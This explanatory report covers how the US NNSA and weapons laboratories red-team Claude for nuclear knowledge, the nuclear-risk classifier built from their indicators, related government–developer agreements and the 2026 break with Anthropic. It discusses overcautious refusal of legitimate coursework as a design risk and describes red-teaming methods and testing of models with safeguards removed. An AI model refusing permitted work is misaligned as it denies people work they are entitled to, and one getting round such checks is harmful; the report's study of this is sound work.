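# How the US nuclear weapons agency helps set what AI models refuse to say about nuclear matters

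## What are the NNSA and the weapons laboratories, and who else works on nuclear questions?

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the semi-autonomous part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. It also runs programmes against the spread of nuclear weapons and against nuclear terrorism. Since 2024 its staff have tested whether commercial AI models give out knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. In 2025 the agency helped Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, build an automatic filter for conversations about nuclear matters.

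People with different purposes may ask a chatbot the same question, and the service has little besides their words to tell them apart. For example, three people might ask how an outsider can tell whether a uranium enrichment plant is making reactor fuel or material for a bomb. A student needs the answer for a nuclear engineering course. An arms control researcher is writing a paper on what inspectors should look for under a new agreement. An official in a government that wants a bomb wants to know what inspectors notice in order to hide it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* describes the same difficulty using the example of a scientist who asks about reactors and a spy who is after weapons secrets.

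Someone still has to decide which of these questions the chatbot answers. Anthropic says an overcautious system might refuse legitimate coursework, while a permissive one might help bad actors. An AI service's refusal boundary is the line between the nuclear questions it answers and those it declines, blocks or flags.

### What the NNSA does

Congress established the NNSA in 2000, but its work began with the wartime Manhattan Project. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2025) lists four missions: the weapons stockpile, nonproliferation, counterterrorism and counterproliferation, and reactors for the Navy's ships and submarines. The naval work has little bearing on chatbots. Separate offices handle the other three missions, and NNSA's *Leadership and Offices* describes each office in a line or two.

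Defense Programs is responsible for keeping the US warhead stockpile safe, secure and reliable, and is currently running seven warhead modernization programmes.

Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation works around the world to keep states and other groups from developing nuclear weapons or acquiring the material, equipment and expertise for them. Its staff remove weapons-usable material from civilian sites and review applications to export nuclear technology. They also develop technology for verifying treaties and for safeguards, the inspections and material accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

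The NNSA's Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation office prepares for a stolen weapon, an improvised device or missing radioactive material, and responds to nuclear incidents. Its head spoke for the agency when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first reported the tests of Claude.

The NNSA asked Congress for $32.8 billion for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Weapons account for $27.4 billion of that, or about 84 percent. Nonproliferation and counterterrorism share an account of $2.39 billion, about 7 percent. The request cuts the nonproliferation programmes by 10 percent, to $1.69 billion, and raises counterterrorism and incident response by 29 percent, to $686 million. The subprogramme that works on treaty verification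 and IAEA safeguards technology would get $214 million, less than one percent of the total request. These shares give a fair idea of what most people in the organisation work on, but they are a crude guide to who has a say over AI models, since testing a chatbot costs almost nothing compared with rebuilding a warhead.

### The weapons laboratories

The NNSA has around 2,000 federal employees, while its contractors employ approximately 60,000 people, mostly at eight laboratories, plants and sites, according to NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The government owns the sites, but companies or consortia run them. Three of the eight are the weapons laboratories, where scientists and engineers design US nuclear weapons and assess whether the existing ones still work.

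| Laboratory | Founded | Permanent staff (October 2024) | Part in the weapon | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 1943 | 12,800 | Nuclear explosive; also makes some components | Battelle, Texas A&M and the University of California |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | 1949 | 14,200 | Nonnuclear components; fitting the whole weapon together and to its missile or aircraft | A Honeywell subsidiary |
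| Lawrence Livermore, California | 1952 | 8,600 | Nuclear explosive | Bechtel, the University of California and others |

The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992, so the laboratories rely on computer simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They have some of the most powerful computers in the world, and staff who can tell whether a paragraph about weapons physics is right. AI developers cannot easily get this expertise, though they can buy computers.

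Argonne, Pacific Northwest and other DOE laboratories contribute to NNSA work alongside the three weapons laboratories. Anthropic credits "DOE national laboratories" with helping to build its filter but does not name them, so readers cannot tell from its announcement how much of the work weapons designers did.

### Why a developer cannot judge nuclear risk alone

The US government keeps secret many of the facts that would settle whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous. Much of this information is Restricted Data, the legal category that covers weapons design, the production of fissile material and its use to produce energy.

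Suppose an employee of an AI company asks the company's model about a sensitive weapons topic and gets a confident technical paragraph. The paragraph may be correct, or it may be a plausible invention of the kind language models often produce. The employee could find out only by comparing it with the secret facts, which they have no lawful access to.

She can't simply ask someone who has, either. *Understanding Classification* (2012), a Department of Energy booklet for employees with a new security clearance (official permission to handle secrets), tells those who come across classified information in a newspaper or on the internet not to comment on whether it is accurate or secret. A "yes" would confirm the information to anyone listening, and a "no" would help them narrow the search. The booklet is older than today's chatbots, but the "no comment" policy is still part of the federal rules,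 and an official faces the same problem when a company asks about a model's output. Hiring people with clearances only partly solves the company's problem, because they are not allowed to explain their judgement to colleagues without one.

Anthropic says it went to the NNSA because weapons information is sensitive. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) makes a more general version of the argument, crediting governments with deep expertise in national security. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department body that tests the most advanced models and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025.

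The partners worked around the secrecy problem in two steps. First, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, trying to draw harmful output from the model to find its weaknesses. The agency then wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that separate potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from benign ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a secrecy level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's team, though neither side has published it. Anthropic therefore knows what to look for, but when the reason for an item is secret, it presumably has to take the NNSA's word.

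Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in nuclear safety and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, questions whether there is a danger here for the NNSA to judge. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, she says, the filter is moot. This is a good answer to the fear that a chatbot will recite secret documents, but a weaker one to the worry that a model could assemble public physics and engineering into something useful to a weapons programme. Both the company and its critics will find it hard to measure how well a model can do that if they cannot check the result against real weapons data.

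### Who else works on nuclear questions

Reactor engineers, hospital physicists and students all need technical nuclear answers. Three other groups stand closer to the refusal boundary, because their subject is nuclear weapons or the material for them:

- Arms control analysts study arsenals, budgets and treaties, and write assessments for legislators, diplomats and the press.
- IAEA safeguards analysts work out whether a state has accounted for its nuclear material, and produce findings and inspection methods for the IAEA and its member states.
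- Open-source analysts study nuclear programmes from satellite images, trade records and official statements, and publish reports for governments, journalists and other researchers.

These people are the outside analysts, except for those who work for the NNSA or its laboratories. The NNSA also has its own people working on treaty verification and IAEA safeguards.

Such work can, for example, put the agency's budget figures in context. The NNSA describes its 2027 request for weapons as an increase of about 35 percent, and notes that the comparison leaves out extra money from a separate law. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, includes that money in its 2026 baseline of $24.2 billion, which makes the increase about 13 percent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation uses the same baseline in its budget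 briefing. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one gets a lopsided picture. This sort of analysis needs no weapons physics, but a good deal more technical knowledge is needed to judge what a foreign enrichment plant could produce or how an inspector might confirm that a warhead is real.

Outside analysts and AI developers do not know each other well. Sylvia Mishra, who directs nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US non-profit, spoke of the "two often siloed worlds of nuclear and AI policy" in *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator*, which announced a training programme meant to bring them together. When the two sides do meet, they often discuss topics other than chatbots. Experts at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) saw much room for policy on AI in the systems that command and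 control nuclear weapons, and also considered how AI tools could reduce nuclear risks.

### Three pairs of words

The two fields also share some vocabulary and mean different things by it.

In AI, a classifier is a system that sorts items under labels. Anthropic compares its nuclear classifier, which labels conversations as concerning or benign, to an email spam filter. DOE uses the same word for people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), an "RD Derivative Classifier" is a person with special training who determines whether a document contains Restricted Data. This official applies secrecy classification, the legal marking of information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its release could do. Anthropic's system can label a conversation as concerning even if the conversation contains nothing secret. Anthropic's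 announcement uses both senses when it describes how the NNSA prepares its list at a suitable "classification level" and Anthropic's staff turn the list into a "classifier".

The word "safeguards" is more confusing, because its two meanings can fit the same sentence. Nuclear specialists use it for the IAEA's inspections and accounting. Anthropic uses it for its measures against misuse of its models, and the team that works on them is called Safeguards. A nuclear specialist who reads that a company is improving its "nuclear safeguards" could easily think the company is helping inspectors. "AI protections" is a clearer name for a developer's measures.

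Open-source analysts work from sources available to the public, which is what "open source" means in intelligence work. They have no special connection with open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, and may well do all their work with a closed commercial model.

### The layers of a refusal boundary

An AI service draws its refusal boundary in several places, and they need not agree with one another.

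The developer begins with a written usage policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the service and typically bans weapons development. The policy distinguishes between users by their purpose, so it allows a researcher's paper on inspections but forbids an official's plan to evade them, even if the two ask very similar questions. A written policy does not prevent misuse by itself.

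Developers next train the model on many examples of requests that it should turn down, and the finished model declines similar requests. Users see these refusals in the chat. The model has little information beyond the text it is given, so it can consider a user's purpose only as far as the user states it, and the official can falsely claim to be a student.

The classifier is separate from the model that writes the answers. It reads the conversation and attaches a label, which affects the user only if the developer acts on it. The developer may stop the answer, or let it through and pass the conversation on for review. Press coverage has blurred the difference between labeling and blocking. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that the classifier "can block" concerning conversations, and gave building nuclear reactors as an example. Anthropic itself described an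 experimental addition that monitors a percentage of Claude traffic, with a further tool that reviews several flagged conversations together, and it counted discussions of nuclear energy as benign. A benign conversation labeled as concerning is a false positive, and its effect on the user depends on whether the developer blocks flagged conversations or only reviews them.

Lastly, the developer can warn the user, restrict the service or close the account. It can base this decision on many conversations over weeks, while a refusal in the chat is usually based on just one.

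The NNSA's documented contribution is to the classifier. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the agency's red-teaming also changed what Claude learned to refuse. An arms control researcher who gets a refusal therefore cannot tell from it whether the NNSA's list contributed. She may also get a full answer and never learn that the classifier flagged her conversation.

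## Which partnerships exist, and what happened to them in 2026?

When Semafor reported on the classifier on 21 August 2025, the NNSA and Anthropic had already worked together for more than a year. Theirs is the best documented of several arrangements between AI companies and the US nuclear agencies. Some test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Others give weapons scientists a model for their own work, and have little to do with what the public can ask a chatbot. The two kinds are easy to confuse because the same laboratories take part in both.

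The companies took part voluntarily. Presidents and departments gave instructions to federal agencies, but the agencies needed a developer's agreement to access its models. This arrangement worked as long as the government and the developer were on good terms, and in February 2026 the government and Anthropic fell out.

### The first tests of Claude

NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios, and the pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model (one of the most advanced available) in a top secret environment before. It used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use.

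Some accounts date the partnership to February 2024 rather than April. The dates could both be right if the two sides agreed to work together in February and started testing in April, but Anthropic also uses April for the partnership. The pilot was due to run through February 2025, which adds to the confusion, and Axios had to correct its story on this point.

Neither side appears to have published the agreement, so outsiders cannot see what Anthropic promised or how either side could end it. Anthropic describes the work as voluntary cooperation.

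In November 2024 Axios wrote that it was unclear whether such testing would survive the change of president. The testing continued, at least for a while. Seven months into President Trump's second term, Anthropic wrote that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations and that they had since built the classifier together. It also promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the agency.

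### The NNSA becomes the government's nuclear tester

The NNSA began testing Claude before the government had settled which agencies should test AI models for which risks. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Commerce Department divided the work in August 2024. DOE and the NNSA lead the evaluation of models for nuclear threats and for radiological ones, which involve radioactive material but no nuclear explosion. They can do this before or after a model's release, with or without secret information. Commerce leads the negotiations with AI companies for access to their models, so a developer that signs an agreement with Commerce might have staff from a weapons laboratory test its model.

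The memorandum between the two departments is not legally binding. It runs for five years, until August 2029, but either side can leave on 30 days' notice. DOE cited section 646 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, a general power to make contracts and agreements, as its legal authority. That power extends to agreements with private companies, so it would probably cover the work with Anthropic, although neither party seems to have publicly cited it for that work.

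Anthropic and OpenAI also signed agreements with the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, in August 2024. The agreements let the institute test their models for national security risks before release.

Two months later the White House turned the NNSA's role into an instruction. It came in President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), numbered NSM-25. Under section 3.3(f)(iii) of the *Memorandum*, DOE had 120 days to "seek to develop the capability" for rapid, systematic testing of models for nuclear and radiological risk. It was to act mainly through the NNSA, and to work closely with the AI Safety Institute and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence. Biden asked for four things:

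- computing facilities that could run both open and secret tests, including tests with Restricted Data;
- automated evaluations, which the agencies would update regularly;
- an interface through which human experts could red-team a model;
- the technical and legal means to move models into these facilities quickly and securely, whether they belonged to the government or a company or were free for anyone to download.

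As the last item shows, the plan depended on the developers' cooperation. The NNSA could download an open model, but it could test a company's private model in its own facilities only if the company handed it over, and nothing in the section required a company to do so. The 120 days ended on 21 February 2025, a month after Biden left office.

The Department of Energy took this instruction as a mandate to lead. Its *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) describes the NNSA as leading the nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models for the whole US government. Trump left the instruction in place for more than a year, then rescinded it in June 2026.

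In November 2024, the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute also announced a body to coordinate the testers, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. The taskforce's subjects included nuclear and radiological security, biology and cyberattacks. According to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024), the first members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten DOE laboratories, including all three weapons laboratories. Members were to develop evaluation methods and run red-teaming exercises together. The department expected more federal agencies to join but did not mention seats for AI developers or outside analysts.

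The taskforce and the institute, under its new name, both continued after the Biden administration ended. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's policies. With Anthropic and OpenAI, that makes five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

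CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can also find abilities that the safeguards would normally hide. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. These arrangements would suit nuclear testing well, but CAISI's announcement does not mention nuclear risk or break down the evaluations by subject. The agreements may give the NNSA a way to test models from all five developers, but there is no public evidence of how often it has used them.

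### Models for the laboratories

On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with the national laboratories under which it and Microsoft would install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Scientists from all three weapons laboratories would be able to use the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a secret network, and that the laboratories already used OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes, such as energy research and designing new materials.

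Most of the uses that OpenAI listed were civilian, but it also agreed to support the laboratories' work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. For this work, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promises "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It is unclear whether these researchers also review the uses or only advise while someone else reviews them. They more likely do both, since a reviewer would need a clearance to see the details of secret work. OpenAI did not say whether a reviewer could reject a proposed use, and Los Alamos did not mention the review in its own announcement.

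This review also differs from the NNSA's work on Claude, in which the agency's experts considered what Claude might tell its users. OpenAI's researchers would consider what government scientists do with a model. An arms control researcher who asks ChatGPT a question has no reason to think the Venado agreement affects the answer.

OpenAI had already worked with Los Alamos on whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, and it expected broader collaboration on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to follow its agreement to supply models. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) describes the shared use of Venado and further biology evaluations with Los Alamos, but does not mention testing models for nuclear risk. The published record shows no such testing under the agreement, though OpenAI may have done some without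 announcing it, since much of the work would be secret.

OpenAI's newer commitments are also about supply and are part of the Genesis Mission, a DOE programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. OpenAI is giving about 2,000 researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, its coding system, and putting $3 million towards two large scientific projects.

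The NNSA has its own part in Genesis. Its head, Brandon Williams, told an AWS conference that his job was "to run the dark side of that", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Around the same time, the agency approved its first cloud service for secret Restricted Data, which it developed with AWS. Earlier in 2026, it had given AWS $10 million to pilot AI in a secret cloud. The money came from the NNSA's weapons office, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*.

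The new cloud service resembles the secret computing facilities that Biden asked for in 2024, and the NNSA could presumably test models there. But the agency has described the service only as a tool for its own work.

| Arrangement | Parties | Legal footing | Nuclear-risk testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming of Claude, from April 2024 | NNSA and Anthropic | Voluntary; terms unpublished | Yes |
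| Memorandum of understanding, August 2024 | DOE (with the NNSA) and Commerce | Non-binding agreement between departments | Yes: DOE leads it |
| TRAINS Taskforce, November 2024 | Federal agencies and ten DOE laboratories | Set up to carry out NSM-25 | Within its remit; no nuclear results announced |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | CAISI and five developers | Voluntary agreements | Possible; none announced |
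| Venado agreement, January 2025 | OpenAI, Microsoft and the weapons laboratories | Voluntary agreement; terms unpublished | No: supplies models |
| Genesis pilot, 2026 | NNSA and AWS | $10 million federal contract | No: supplies computing |

The first row is the only one where both the agency and the developer have confirmed that NNSA staff tested a named commercial model for nuclear risk. That partnership was also the most exposed to the events that followed.

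### The break with Anthropic

The dispute began over military contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or to fire weapons without human involvement. The two sides also argued about a nuclear issue, though a different one from the NNSA's. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that they disagreed over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical attack.

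Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday 27 February 2026 to agree. About an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that federal agencies must "immediately cease" using the company's technology. In the same post, he gave agencies six months, until late August, to phase it out.

Trump's order covered every federal agency, including the NNSA. A spokesperson told Salem that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as the President had directed. The department did not say that it had ended anything, and it did not mention the red-teaming or the classifier. Red-teaming could count as a "use" of Anthropic's technology, because testers have to run the model. But DOE could also reasonably decide that the President meant to stop officials relying on Claude, not to stop them checking it for dangerous knowledge. DOE does not appear to have published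 the outcome of its review.

Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. He announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban could have extended to the weapons laboratories, because Honeywell, whose subsidiary runs Sandia, also sells to the military.

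The formal notice seems to have been narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it applied only where customers used Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Microsoft's lawyers also concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on non-defense projects. Published dates for the designation differ by a day or more because they refer to different steps. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026) uses 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, while Fortune (2026) reports the Pentagon's public statement of 5 March.

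The NNSA is part of DOE, not the Pentagon, so the designation did not directly govern the NNSA's tests of Claude. DOE's decision in its own review therefore matters more for these tests than the September 2026 appeals ruling in the dispute over the designation.

### The new rules of June 2026

In June Trump signed two documents on AI and national security. One created a voluntary scheme for vetting new models, and the other withdrew Biden's instruction to the NNSA.

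Trump signed the first, an executive order, on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. News reports described the order broadly. For instance, the headline of PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) refers to "national security risks". But the scheme in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers only one such risk, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

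Under the scheme, government experts first devise secret tests of cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model scores high enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other trusted partners. Trump also ruled out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

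DOE and the NNSA have no named role in this scheme. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. They consult the Commerce Department and White House officials, and coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate". The NNSA might be included under that phrase, but it would have little to do, because whether a model is covered depends on its hacking ability, not its nuclear knowledge.

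Some members of Congress want DOE to have a much larger role. The law firm King & Spalding cites the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to take part in a new DOE programme to evaluate advanced AI systems. If Congress passed it, DOE would no longer need each company's consent.

Trump's second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSM-25's instruction to build rapid testing of AI models for nuclear risks, in section 3.3(f)(iii), therefore no longer stands. It is unclear whether anyone in the White House specifically wanted to end that work. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) criticizes NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for making the military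 dependent on single suppliers, neither of which has much to do with nuclear risk testing.

Under the published part of the new memorandum, the Secretary of Energy must help plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range, share data and models with other security agencies, and apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission. He must also form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI technology from theft, and these may include joint red-teaming. None of this is an order to test models for nuclear risk, but Trump also called for a secret annex within 90 days, which could contain one.

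The NNSA can do this testing without an order. Its staff were already red-teaming Claude six months before Biden signed his memorandum, and the agreement between DOE and Commerce relies on powers that Congress gave the two departments. When Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, he removed the agency's duty to test but left its legal powers unchanged. Without that duty, the testing is easier to drop when money and staff are short. The status of the TRAINS Taskforce is less clear. CAISI described it as active in May 2026, but Biden's officials had created it to carry out the memorandum that Trump then rescinded.

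Relations with Anthropic worsened again that month. Ten days after signing the order on voluntary vetting, the administration directed the company to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to comply, although the company did not think the government's security concern justified the step. The directive restricted outside analysts far more broadly than a nuclear filter would. It would have barred most IAEA staff, who come from many countries, from using these models for any question.

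### Has the nuclear testing of Claude continued?

Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the testing of Claude on nuclear matters stopped, continued or resumed after February 2026. The circumstantial evidence is mixed.

Trump's order was broad enough to end the partnership. DOE put all its uses of Anthropic's technology under review, and the six months for phasing them out ended in late August. Since June, no published presidential instruction has required the NNSA to test any model.

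But parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The Decoder still counted the company among CAISI's five partners in May. In June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that US intelligence agencies had worked with Anthropic to test Mythos on the government's secret computer systems, where it found weaknesses within hours. This was a search for software flaws, and the official said nothing about nuclear risk, but it shows that agencies could work with the company when they had a strong enough reason.

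Trump's June memorandum also allows such exceptions. It directs the heads of national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for example by keeping the power to switch off a system the military depends on. The agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include "test and evaluation arrangements". They must report each waiver to two of the President's assistants, but they do not have to tell the public. If DOE concluded it needed a waiver to keep testing Claude, it could have obtained one without anyone outside the government knowing.

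Anthropic operates the classifier itself, so it could keep it running without the agency. But it would have nobody with access to the secret facts to check new versions or revise the list of nuclear risk indicators. Anthropic would be applying the NNSA's 2025 judgement to newer, more capable models. If the list led the classifier to flag too much legitimate work on arms control or IAEA safeguards, Anthropic would have to correct the problem without help from the people who wrote the list.

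## How do the weapons laboratories test a model, and what do they disclose?

Most of what the public knows about the NNSA's tests of Claude comes from a few paragraphs by Anthropic and some quotes in the press. Government experts questioned a copy of the model inside a secret computer system and sent the company a summary of their findings. Neither side has published the questions, the number of testers or any results.

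It is unclear how much of this work the weapons laboratories do. Anthropic writes that "NNSA staff" red-teamed Claude, but most US weapons designers work for the contractors that run the laboratories. Laboratory scientists therefore probably helped question Claude or judge its answers, though neither side has confirmed this.

### How the tests work

Questions to Claude ordinarily go to commercial computers. This would be a problem for a weapons expert, because a precise question can give away a secret before the model answers. If an expert keeps asking about one property of a material, for instance, anyone who reads the conversation could guess that the property matters in a weapon.

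The NNSA therefore needed a copy of Claude inside a system approved for secrets, which Axios described as a top secret environment. Approval for Top Secret, a level of secrecy, does not automatically cover Restricted Data, a category with its own rules. NNSA (2026) announced agency-wide approval for its Restricted Data cloud only in June 2026, two years after the tests of Claude began. The earlier testers may have had a narrower approval or kept Restricted Data out of their questions, in which case they could not have asked directly about some of the most sensitive points.

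Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has described the method in more detail. In red-teaming generally, a tester poses as a malicious user, follows up on partial answers and notes when they become useful. A tester working on nuclear topics needs a security clearance to do this well, because someone who knows only the public literature can't tell which follow-up questions matter.

The testers also need a clearance to judge the answers, because they have to compare them with secret facts. Once a cleared expert marks an answer as matching one of those facts, the marked transcript becomes secret too, because any reader could learn from it which of Claude's statements to believe.

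According to Anthropic, the NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with the company to protect sensitive nuclear information. The list of risk indicators behind the classifier is the most detailed information from the tests that Anthropic is known to have received.

### What a summary leaves out

When a developer finds a weakness in its model, it would normally read the conversations where the weakness appeared, train the model on similar ones and rerun the test. Anthropic presumably can't do this with the NNSA's tests. The agency may say in its guidance which broad subjects need attention, but the company has to guess at the rest.

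A summary of test results can also mislead if it leaves out how the test was run. In one of Anthropic's own trials, biologists with doctorates used Claude to plan a difficult piece of laboratory work with a virus. Those who used Claude Opus 4.6 had three days and scored 0.52 on average, while an earlier group who used the older Opus 4.5 had four days and scored 0.61. The lower score could reflect the shorter time rather than a less dangerous model. If the NNSA told Anthropic only that a new model had scored lower than the last one, the company could wrongly conclude that the new model was safer.

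Anthropic published these figures in the system card for Opus 4.6, the document in which it described its tests of the model when it released it. The same card shows how differently the company reports on biological and nuclear risk:

| | Biological risk | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Anthropic, outside contractors and CAISI | NNSA |
| Version of Claude | Several, some with AI protections removed | Not stated |
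| People involved | 20 biologists in one trial; more than a dozen experts in a red-teaming exercise | Not stated |
| Comparison | People with the internet but without Claude | Not stated |
| Level that would cause concern | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors out of 18 in the virus trial | Not stated |
| Result | 6.6 critical errors on average in that trial | Withheld |

Secrecy explains part of the difference. Much of biology is public, while the NNSA has good reason to hide its questions and Claude's answers. But disclosing the number of testers, or whether they used a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, seems unlikely to reveal a weapons secret.

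Los Alamos National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory, has been more open about testing models for biological risk than for nuclear risk. In July 2024, it announced a biological risk study with OpenAI before the study began (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). Experts would carry out a harmless laboratory procedure with help from GPT-4o, and researchers would measure how much the model improved the experts' work. The laboratory also reported that an earlier OpenAI model had provided "mild uplift", meaning that people did slightly better with it than without it.

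Anthropic also does not publish the summary it receives. The NNSA withholds the details from the company, but Anthropic's staff can read the high-level metrics, so these are presumably not secret. Anthropic does not explain why it withholds them. The NNSA may have asked it to, since the government also restricts some sensitive information that is not legally secret.

### The nuclear paragraph in Anthropic's system cards

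Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. In it, Anthropic wrote that it ran no tests of its own in this area, had a formal partnership with the NNSA to evaluate its models, and did not publish the results. The company used almost the same words in the cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It published the Opus 4.6 card in February 2026, shortly before its break with the government.

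All three versions of the paragraph describe the partnership, but none mentions a test of the model the card covers, so the NNSA may have tested each model before release, afterwards, or not at all. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic added that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had examined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities before release, but it did not report how much of their work was nuclear.

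Over the same months, Anthropic became less confident that its models were below a related threshold in its policy, which covers models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build CBRN weapons. In 2025 it judged its models to be "significantly far away" from this threshold. In the Opus 4.6 card it wrote only that they were "short of" it, and that the biological tests it had relied on to rule out such abilities were becoming less useful. This judgement matters for nuclear risk too, because a state programme is the most realistic builder of a nuclear weapon. But all the results Anthropic published to support it were biological, so for the nuclear part readers have to trust Anthropic's reading of a summary they cannot see.

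An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, set chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) thresholds that would require stronger AI protections. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the company gave no reason for the change. They suggest that it may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

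Their guess is plausible, because someone who wants a nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which a chatbot cannot supply. Anthropic may also have been reluctant to tie a public commitment to results it is not allowed to see in full. Trump's order to stop using the company's technology came three days after the new policy, so the order cannot have been the reason for the policy, although the dispute with the Pentagon had already begun.

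Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to strengthen its AI protections if the NNSA had found that Claude could significantly help someone with basic technical training build a nuclear weapon. Williams and Freund report that the new policy keeps a similar commitment for chemical and biological weapons.

The newer documents follow the new policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has headings for chemical and biological risks, automated AI research and cyberattacks, but none for nuclear or radiological risk. Anthropic's summary for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 likewise refers to protections against chemical and biological misuse. The company organizes this part of its system cards around its policy, so the nuclear heading could have disappeared even if the NNSA still tests Claude and the classifier is still on.

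### What other developers publish

OpenAI once published much more about nuclear risk than Anthropic has. For the system card of its o1 model, released in December 2024, OpenAI recruited nine radiological and nuclear specialists through a senior member of its national security team. It screened them for government and industry experience and trained them on its risk thresholds. They then questioned a version of o1 that OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests.

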